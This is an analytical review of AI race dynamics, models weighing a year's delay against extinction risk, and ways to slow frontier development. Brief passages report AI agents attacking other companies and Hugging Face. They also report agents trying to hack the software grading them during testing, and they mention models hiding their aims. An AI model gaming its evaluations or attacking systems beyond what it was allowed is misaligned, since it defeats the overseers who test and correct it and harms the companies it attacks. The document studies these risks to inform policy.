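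Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the business using the model pays for its accidents. His result therefore fits present harms that customers notice, such as a chatbot's bad advice. It fits insecure code less well, because buyers often can't tell when code is insecure. It hardly fits extinction risk, because no company could compensate anyone afterwards. Competition may make companies more careful about some present harms but less careful about extinction risk.

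### When firms can respond to each other

Companies may also restrain themselves out of fear of disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without any law, with the leader stopping until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last.

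The firms in this model know how great the danger is, but real companies have to estimate it. Two labs facing a 10% risk might still race if their managers believed it was 0.1%. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, persuading executives that the danger is real would make restraint easier, which is a reason to talk about extinction that is missing from the distraction argument.

They also reach a different conclusion about information. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, learning that a rival is close can tempt teams to take risks, but they can't use the information to enforce a truce because they choose their level of caution only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that when the danger is high and firms can't watch each other well,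 each would stop if the other did, but they may get stuck waiting to see who stops first.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the danger of racing. He modelled three labs during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each lab uses for research, they take 69 months, and the chance is 4.1%.

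The difference arises because each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the losses that its speed may cause. Gan attributes about 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize. That share falls to 44% if he assumes that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that each racing lab would spend half its computing power on research. The results show how the two pressures could combine, but they don't measure the current race.

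In his model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with the 2013 result, since a team takes more risks when it knows a rival is close, but sharing all findings removes the prize for overtaking that rival. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work secret, so they get little of this benefit.

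*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices in a short, simplified race depended on their opponent's behaviour and on their own position. The researchers found these patterns while exploring the data and had not predicted them. Each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so the experiment can't show how people behave when everyone shares the danger.

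### Shortened tests and late documents

Reports of rushed testing at AI companies are consistent with the idea that competition makes developers less careful, although they rarely prove it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that the company moved the launch up to beat a Google event by one day. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

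The following April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test that lasts a few days could miss such capabilities.

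Companies have also released some models before publishing safety documents for them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the *model card*, a document that describes a model's tests and limitations. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a safety report. Google called its release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When a document is late, people use the model before outsiders can check how carefully the company tested it, though the company may have tested it well and written up the results later.

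It is harder to show that competitors caused the hurry. *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, a newsletter article that cites The Wall Street Journal and The Information, reports that Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI on 1 December 2025 because Google's Gemini 3 had passed OpenAI's best model on key benchmarks. It says OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 two to three weeks ahead of schedule. If so, a rival's progress brought the launch forward, but OpenAI could have done this by moving engineers from other projects, without testing less thoroughly. OpenAI's written policy is more direct evidence. In April 2025 the company changed it to say that it might relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

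Investors may add to the pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that this loss makes it harder to raise money. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes OpenAI's changes of legal structure, from a non-profit to a capped-profit company and then to one without a cap, to its need for capital. This is one interpretation of OpenAI's motives, though the cost of frontier models makes it plausible.

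The stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning in 2026 could make them either less careful or more careful. A company preparing to sell shares wants to show growth, and postponing a model makes that harder. But public companies must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if managers hide them. Concealing a failed safety test might therefore cost a company more after it lists.

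There is also evidence that competition does not always make developers less careful. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that in the weeks before October 2026, OpenAI held back its latest model because of safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models. Its agents had attacked other companies that summer, so holding back may have protected its reputation as well as the public, but a leading lab still slowed down while it had rivals to compete with.

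### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he complained that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure on it, though he didn't accuse either company of faking that work. He said researchers see the danger but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

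This closely resembles the trap in the racing model, where nobody gains by being careful alone. Coxon's account is good evidence that people in the labs reason this way, but weaker evidence that they are right about their competitors, since the belief also gives well-paid researchers a convenient reason to stay.

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% in a personal post replying to Coxon, in which he wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He said that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

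David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, put more of the blame on the company. He had helped to draft its main safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his essay for The Atlantic, in which he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and takes too little care. He wanted safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation, and more safety research before companies build more capable systems.

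Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's policy of learning from early release, which the company calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Such failures may be acceptable for a chatbot that flatters people, but not for an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

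An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The events of that autumn support the quoted claim, but they don't show that Robinson's criticism is wrong, because a company that stops in an emergency can still be careless the rest of the time.

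Coxon and Robinson point to different remedies. If fear of rivals is the main problem, a rule that binds every lab would remove much of it. Robinson thinks new laws will not be enough, because the problem is also cultural. A company used to frequent launches might stay careless even if its competitors slowed down.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei believes that competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that the race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that a responsible company can counteract it with a "Race to the Top". He means setting an example that market forces push other companies to follow, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the best staff. Published risk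 analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

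In terms of the 2013 model, this changes the third rule, because caution would raise a company's score instead of lowering it. This is most likely to work for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to work for delay, because if the leader waits six months, a rival can gain more by catching up than by waiting too. The only evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to candidates.

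A more serious difficulty, which Amodei admits, is that although a leading company has more power to pull others upward, "being ahead also accelerates the field". The "code red" at OpenAI suggests how this can happen, though Google had the lead in that case. Anthropic's lead may have a larger effect if, as METR concluded, its models have been improving about twice as fast as before. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes.

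Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. Anthropic's example encourages other labs to copy its safety practices, but its progress also encourages them to race to superintelligence. He considers those practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals could adopt all of them and still build unsafe superintelligence, only sooner. Hubinger's admission that the company is not clearly on track to align superintelligence supports his view. A defender of Anthropic could answer that it may develop better methods, and that a company at the frontier is in a good position to spread them.

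That defence doesn't require Anthropic to be first. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore pursue that strategy from second place or from a tie. Whether Anthropic should drop back depends on how much influence it would lose, compared with how much its lead speeds up everyone else. Amodei and Mowshowitz don't estimate either amount.

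## What a year of delay costs and what it buys

If AI companies slowed down, the chance of extinction might fall, but people would also wait longer for whatever good AI can do, and some would die waiting. A case for delay has to account for those deaths. Amodei (2026) argues for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he also mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

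### The break-even sum

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then result in 60 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save the same number of people in expectation. Counting only people now alive, the delay would therefore save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk by more than that, for example from 10% to below 9.25%.

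The break-even figure is rough, and it falls a little when the risk of extinction is high, because AI can save people only if it doesn't cause extinction. If that risk is 20%, AI has an 80% chance of saving the 60 million, so the break-even figure is about 0.6 percentage points.

Assuming that AI would prevent every death is very optimistic. If it prevented half of them, the break-even figure would halve. Even if every cure needs ten years of trials after AI arrives, a year's delay still postpones every cure by a year, so it causes about the same number of deaths. That number falls only if something other than AI is holding the cures up. If trials and factories are the bottleneck, for example, and getting AI a year later delays cures by only a month, the break-even figure is about 0.06 points. Researchers could also keep using existing models to look for drugs while the strongest models improved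 more slowly.

Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower the figure too, since many of the people who die each year are old. If AI could cure diseases but not ageing, and everyone who would have died in a given year gained ten years, a year's delay would mean the loss of 600 million years of life. The average person has roughly 40 years left, so extinction would mean the loss of about 320 billion, and the figure would be 0.19 points. But if AI could stop ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a 20-year-old, and the figure would return to 0.75.

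Benefits other than longer life raise the reduction in extinction risk needed to make a delay worthwhile. If AI doubled the quality of everyone's remaining 40 years without adding to them, a year's delay would have to lower a small risk by about 1.3 percentage points, because 8 billion people would each spend another year living as they do now. The required reduction would also be larger if there were other threats to humanity that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war.

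Future generations change the result far more than any of these adjustments.

| What one assumes | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI doubles the quality of life but doesn't lengthen it | 1.3 percentage points |
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI gives those who would have died ten more years | 0.19 points |
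| A year's delay in AI delays cures by a month | 0.06 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, and a trillion future lives count as much as present ones | 0.006 points |

A reduction of 0.75 percentage points is harder to achieve when the risk is smaller. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a year of delay must remove about 7% of it to be worthwhile, while for someone who puts it at 1%, the year must remove three-quarters. At 0.5%, a year of delay would do people now alive more harm than good even if it removed the risk completely, unless AI's medical benefits were smaller than the calculation assumes.

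The calculation also assumes that slower development delays the benefits. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This idea has some merit, because racing could delay the benefits too. If racing brought a 10% chance of an accident so bad that governments banned advanced AI for ten years, it would delay the benefits by a year on average, as much as a deliberate one-year delay.

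### How much risk economic growth is worth

AI might also make people much richer, and economists have a standard way to compare income with the risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applied it to a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but there is a constant yearly risk that everyone dies. Jones asks when the society should switch the AI off.

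The calculation goes as follows:

1. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American. That comes from valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.
2. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, running the AI for another year costs 1% of six, or 6% of consumption. It brings growth of 10%, so the society should keep going.
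3. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The ratio of six rises. When it reaches ten, the cost is 10% of consumption, which equals the gain, and the society should stop.

In general, AI development should stop when the value of a year of life, relative to consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. Population size doesn't affect when to stop, because everyone shares both the gain and the danger.

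The time the ratio takes to rise from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1, known as logarithmic utility, means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the chance of extinction over that period is one in three.

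With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, so welfare has a ceiling. In Jones's calibration, infinite wealth would make an average American's life only one-sixth better. The ratio reaches ten after consumption has risen by 57%, so the society should run the AI for about 4.5 years and accept a total risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

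If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI costs 12% of consumption in its first year and brings only 10%, so the society should never switch it on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". Because doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none, the model is a poor guide to policy and is more useful for showing which facts matter.

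One of those is whether AI would lengthen lives. In a second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or the society enjoys the benefits permanently. He calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
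| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises it about sixfold. This is because people can have enough consumption, but in these models each extra year of life is worth as much as the last. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine lowering the death rate, unless one assumes logarithmic utility. Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that a society should accept almost any chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

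Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowered the rate at which his society discounts future welfare, keeping the coefficient at 2 and consumption infinite. The acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stayed the same, because the future welfare that extinction would destroy counted for more. If lifespans increased, it rose from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

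That 91% is hard to take seriously as advice, because the society in this model must take the gamble immediately or give up AI for ever. A society that cared about distant generations could instead spend 50 years making AI safer, and its descendants would still get nearly all the benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to allow a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error that had stopped his code from finding the best overall policy, and in the new results pausing was optimal in some cases.

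### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argues that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would lose the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on his most conservative estimate. But stars last for billions of years, and 10 million years is only one per cent of a billion. By the same reasoning, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

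This conclusion depends on the contestable moral premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom said in the same paper that the conclusion would not hold for someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. That person has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes up that second view and considers only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long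 as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This limit depends almost entirely on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Both figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Call the yearly death rate before superintelligence *m*₀, the death rate afterwards *m*₁, and the rate at which the risk falls *r*. The best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to

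(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

This follows the same logic as the break-even sum, in that people should wait as long as another year of research raises their chance of survival by more than a year of ordinary mortality lowers it. Binder (2021) had used a similar rule in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, with the background risk of extinction in place of ordinary deaths. He was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher one.

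Bostrom's results depend on the simplifying assumption that one person in 40 dies each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. That is 2.5% of people, or 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The actual rate is lower for now because most people alive today are decades away from old age, so about a third as many people would die during a short wait as he assumes. Putting today's death rate into his formula changes some of the results a great deal. The table starts from a 20% risk of extinction.

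| Risk falls each year by | Best wait in Bostrom's model | Risk at launch | Best wait at today's death rate | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% | 11 years | 6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 4.3 years | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% | 1.8 years | 0.3% |

The 11-year wait is somewhat too long, because people alive today would age and die at a higher rate as it went on. The best wait would still be years instead of months. Even with this correction, waiting is pointless if safety research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if it makes very fast progress. The longest waits make sense when progress is slow but real.

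*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports that if people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait in the 10% row rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of only 1% a year, the same discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. A large improvement in the quality of life shortens the waits again.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model, in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to be worth studying. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. At those rates, nearly half the risk is gone after 1.3 years. If such a system is five years away and the current risk is 50%, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years. In many of the cases he models, it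 is also better to develop that system sooner.

The model supports a late pause because Bostrom assumed that research would be most productive then. The assumption is reasonable, since researchers can test a real system in ways they can't test an imagined one. But the model also puts all the danger at the moment of launch. A system could do serious damage before anyone decided to launch it, and the Hugging Face attack suggests how. Amodei says the agents also tried to hack the software that was grading their performance, so the attack seems to have begun in testing. Rushing to build the system could also be dangerous, particularly if competition makes developers less careful.

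A fixed pause also can't adjust to new evidence about a system's safety. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, people launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years in one scenario and shorten it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. They help only if the people in charge act on the results, and OpenAI's shortened tests give some reason to doubt that they will.

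### Who gains from waiting

The best time to launch differs from person to person. Someone with a year to live has little to lose from an early launch and much to gain, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades. Bostrom argues that old, sick, poor or miserable people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income. Higher consumption would matter more to someone in a very poor country than to a rich American, so a bigger gamble could be worth it for the poorer person.

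Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach these people. A new drug would do little for a patient who couldn't afford it, and the rejuvenation that Bostrom's results depend on might be expensive or slow to spread. If it went first to the rich, the poor would bear the same risk of extinction for a smaller and later reward. Grandparents may also care more about their grandchildren's prospects than their own. Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out, because grandchildren care about their grandparents too.

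The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, and Bostrom's reasoning should make a fairly early launch attractive at that age. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a defence of accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. "Accelerationism" doesn't quite fit a paper that often recommends a pause, although it does fit the paper's advice to hurry until the pause begins.

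A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states its conclusions too boldly for a paper built on such unusual assumptions. Its line about surgery, for example, appears without a reminder that the analysis leaves out future generations. Another commenter replied that governments usually consider an even narrower group, since voters care relatively little about people in other countries, let alone people not yet conceived. That is a fair description of politics but a weaker defence of the moral argument, because ignoring people's interests, however common, doesn't make those interests unimportant.

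Bostrom argues that the case for waiting would be much stronger if ordinary medicine learned to slow ageing, because people alive today could then wait decades for safer AI and still expect to benefit. The same would be true if people could see the discovery coming. He doesn't say how likely such a discovery is, although he thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. People who want to delay superintelligence therefore have a reason to fund research on ageing.

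He also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, decide that it had been pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects. Computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards (a *compute overhang*). A temporary pause might also become permanent. Because of these dangers, a delay has to reduce risk by more to be worthwhile, though how much more depends on how people carry it out.

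### Learning before an irreversible step

Bostrom and Jones mostly treat delay as a way to make AI safer. It can also be worth waiting to find out whether AI is safe. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of causing permanent damage. If it is harmless, adopting it now brings benefits worth 20 in total, and adopting it a year later brings 19. If it is harmful, adopting it does damage worth 100. Adopting it now has an expected value of 8 (90% of 20, minus 10% of 100). Waiting a year to learn whether it is harmless, and adopting it only if it is, has an expected value of 17.1 (90% of 19).

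Waiting is better here because the damage is permanent. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 1, adopting it now would be worth 17.9, and they should do so. The same uncertainty can therefore justify delaying one technology and quickly trying another. A quick trial is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters people, since OpenAI withdrew one within days, but not for a system that could kill everyone.

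*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that adopts a new technology while learning about its dangers. The best policy in the model is usually to start slowly and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because society has more to lose by adopting it before anyone understands it.

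In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage it causes. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough, because waiting may be worthwhile in one sector and wasteful in another.

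The model concerns adoption, so it applies most directly to present harms. A hospital can try a new system on one ward before buying it for all of them. Slow adoption gives much less protection against an AI system that escapes from the lab that trained it. The argument also holds only if people learn while they wait. Another year of using Epic's sepsis tool, for example, would have taught hospitals little if outside researchers hadn't checked its results.

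### A year or two, or many years

All these models need to know how fast the risk would fall, and this is where supporters of slower development disagree among themselves.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one, because nobody could have said how to use the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models become critically powerful, and they used it well, he believes the risk would fall greatly.

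The recent acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind about the need for it. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

On this reasoning, the period that matters is the one between the first models informative enough to study and the first models too dangerous to build. A pause in 2023 might have delayed both by six months and left that interval unchanged. Bostrom's assumption that safety research goes fastest on capable systems supports the same conclusion.

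But Amodei's argument covers only technical research. Nobody needed a more capable model to write the shared safety protocols that the 2023 letter asked for. Amodei now wants outside evaluators to have access like that of staff, and says that society needs time to deliberate. Companies and governments could have used a pause in 2023 to start on both, though they might have wasted it.

The AI Futures Project considers a slowdown of a year or two far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the group that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. Its members don't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the safety work. They would rather pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible.

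Part of this disagreement could be about the goal. Suppose the risk starts at 20%.

| Risk falls each year by | Risk after two years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 28 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.3 years |

In the middle row, two extra years greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei hopes, but making it very small takes much longer, as the AI Futures Project says. The two sides still disagree, though. Lifland quotes Amodei's November essay as saying that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and infers that Amodei thinks slower development within the United States would probably be enough. If that reading is right, Amodei must expect the risk to fall quickly, perhaps at about the rate in the bottom row.

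Amodei says the risk of disaster from AI isn't fixed and depends on what developers do, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This usefully corrects the models, which assume the risk falls on a set schedule however people behave. The risk would fall more in a year when labs moved their best researchers to alignment than in a year when everyone waited. But Amodei's point doesn't show that good choices would be enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

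Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour. He says slowing to 50 isn't enough: "You need to stop the car!" The analogy is persuasive if the driver can't see the edge at any speed. But slowing down may be enough if it lets the driver see the edge in time to brake, and Amodei claims, roughly, that current models let researchers see further. The analogy also leaves out any harm from stopping, whereas Bostrom's patient will die without the operation, so each comparison builds in the answer its author prefers.

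### Evidence on the pace of alignment research

There is no accepted measure of how fast alignment research lowers the risk of extinction, and no alignment equivalent of METR's scale for capability. Tests show how today's models behave when tested, but much of the worry is about how stronger models will behave later, with more opportunities to do harm. The 70% and 25% rates in Bostrom's model are assumptions, and the AI Futures Project's "many years" is a judgement.

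The indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI quickly corrected the flattering version of GPT-4o, but insecure AI-written code has remained a problem for years. Loss of control may be more like the insecure code, since a model that hides its aims gives users nothing obvious to complain about. But customers rarely demand secure code, so slow progress there may partly reflect a lack of effort.

Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This suggests that a solution is unlikely within a year or two, though a field can advance quickly once someone has a good idea. His statement fits the AI Futures Project's view better than Amodei's. But Hubinger was describing a complete solution, and a delay can be worthwhile without one. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay breaks even when the research done in that year removes only about 7% of that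 risk.

AI could speed up safety research as it has sped up the rest of AI research, and a year of delay would then allow more safety progress than it used to. But designing good evaluations is a large part of safety work, and the models that METR tested couldn't yet do it well enough to be useful. Models may help more with tasks that a computer can score, such as finding inputs that make another model misbehave. If capability research contains more of those tasks than alignment research does, AI will widen the gap between the two fields.

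Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. One reader of the post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the six weeks, because what a delay achieves depends on how many people spend it working on alignment and safety. If the delay postponed all of AI's benefits by six weeks, and those benefits included an end to death, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive.

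## Ways to slow development and how much each one delays

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress gives a median postponement of two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If AI's benefits also arrive only two or three days later, the reduction in extinction risk needed for the delay to break even falls from 0.09 percentage points to about 0.005.

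The delay is short because postponing one stage of a lab's work leaves the other stages running. Other ways of slowing AI have the same problem to different degrees. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so its supporters can claim benefits that a particular mechanism wouldn't bring.

| Method | Work it stops | Work that continues | Modelled delay |
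|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a pretraining run | One large training run | Research, small experiments, improving existing models | 2 to 3 days, for a six-week delay |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | Research with older models, safety tests | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, for a 60 to 90 day wait |
| Research compute cap | Capability research above a set amount of computing power | Serving customers, safety research | About a year, for a 15% cap |
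| Capability threshold with a safety case | Training or using a model above the threshold until assessors accept the case | Everything below the threshold | No fixed length |
| Holding back public release | Sales and public access | All research inside the lab | No estimate, probably close to zero |

### Delaying a pretraining run

While a lab waits to start pretraining, its researchers can test new methods in small experiments, prepare data and keep improving existing models. The run then benefits from six more weeks of discoveries, so the model may be better than the one the lab would have trained on time. This is probably why the modelled delay is a small fraction of the wait.

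A pause would cost a lab far more progress if it also covered small-scale research. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes both kinds of pause and would let a company define its pause around its own teams and projects, because that causes less disruption. However, outsiders may then be unable to tell whether the company has stopped anything it was about to do.

A frontier training run uses a very large number of chips for weeks or months, so an auditor who can see a lab's computing records would probably notice the run. But the lab could call the early part of a run an experiment, or use the chips to train an older model further.

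### A waiting period

A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which a lab may not use a new model to improve later models. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for all frontier labs, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. Researchers can keep using older models during the wait, and Amodei's proposal would not stop a company from selling the new one.

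Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

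Häggström made a simpler estimate, which he meant to be generous. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI, each generation waits 14 days, and no progress happens during the waits, the total delay is 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half that, because research continues during each wait with the best model that has already completed its own, which is only slightly behind the one waiting.

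Suppose each new model makes research twice as fast as the last. During a 14-day wait, the lab works at half the speed the new model would allow, so it loses seven days of progress. Six waits would delay it by 42 days. If each model made research only 20% faster, each wait would delay the lab by about 2.3 days, and six would delay it by 14. The lab would lose the full 84 days only if its staff and older models could do nothing useful during the waits.

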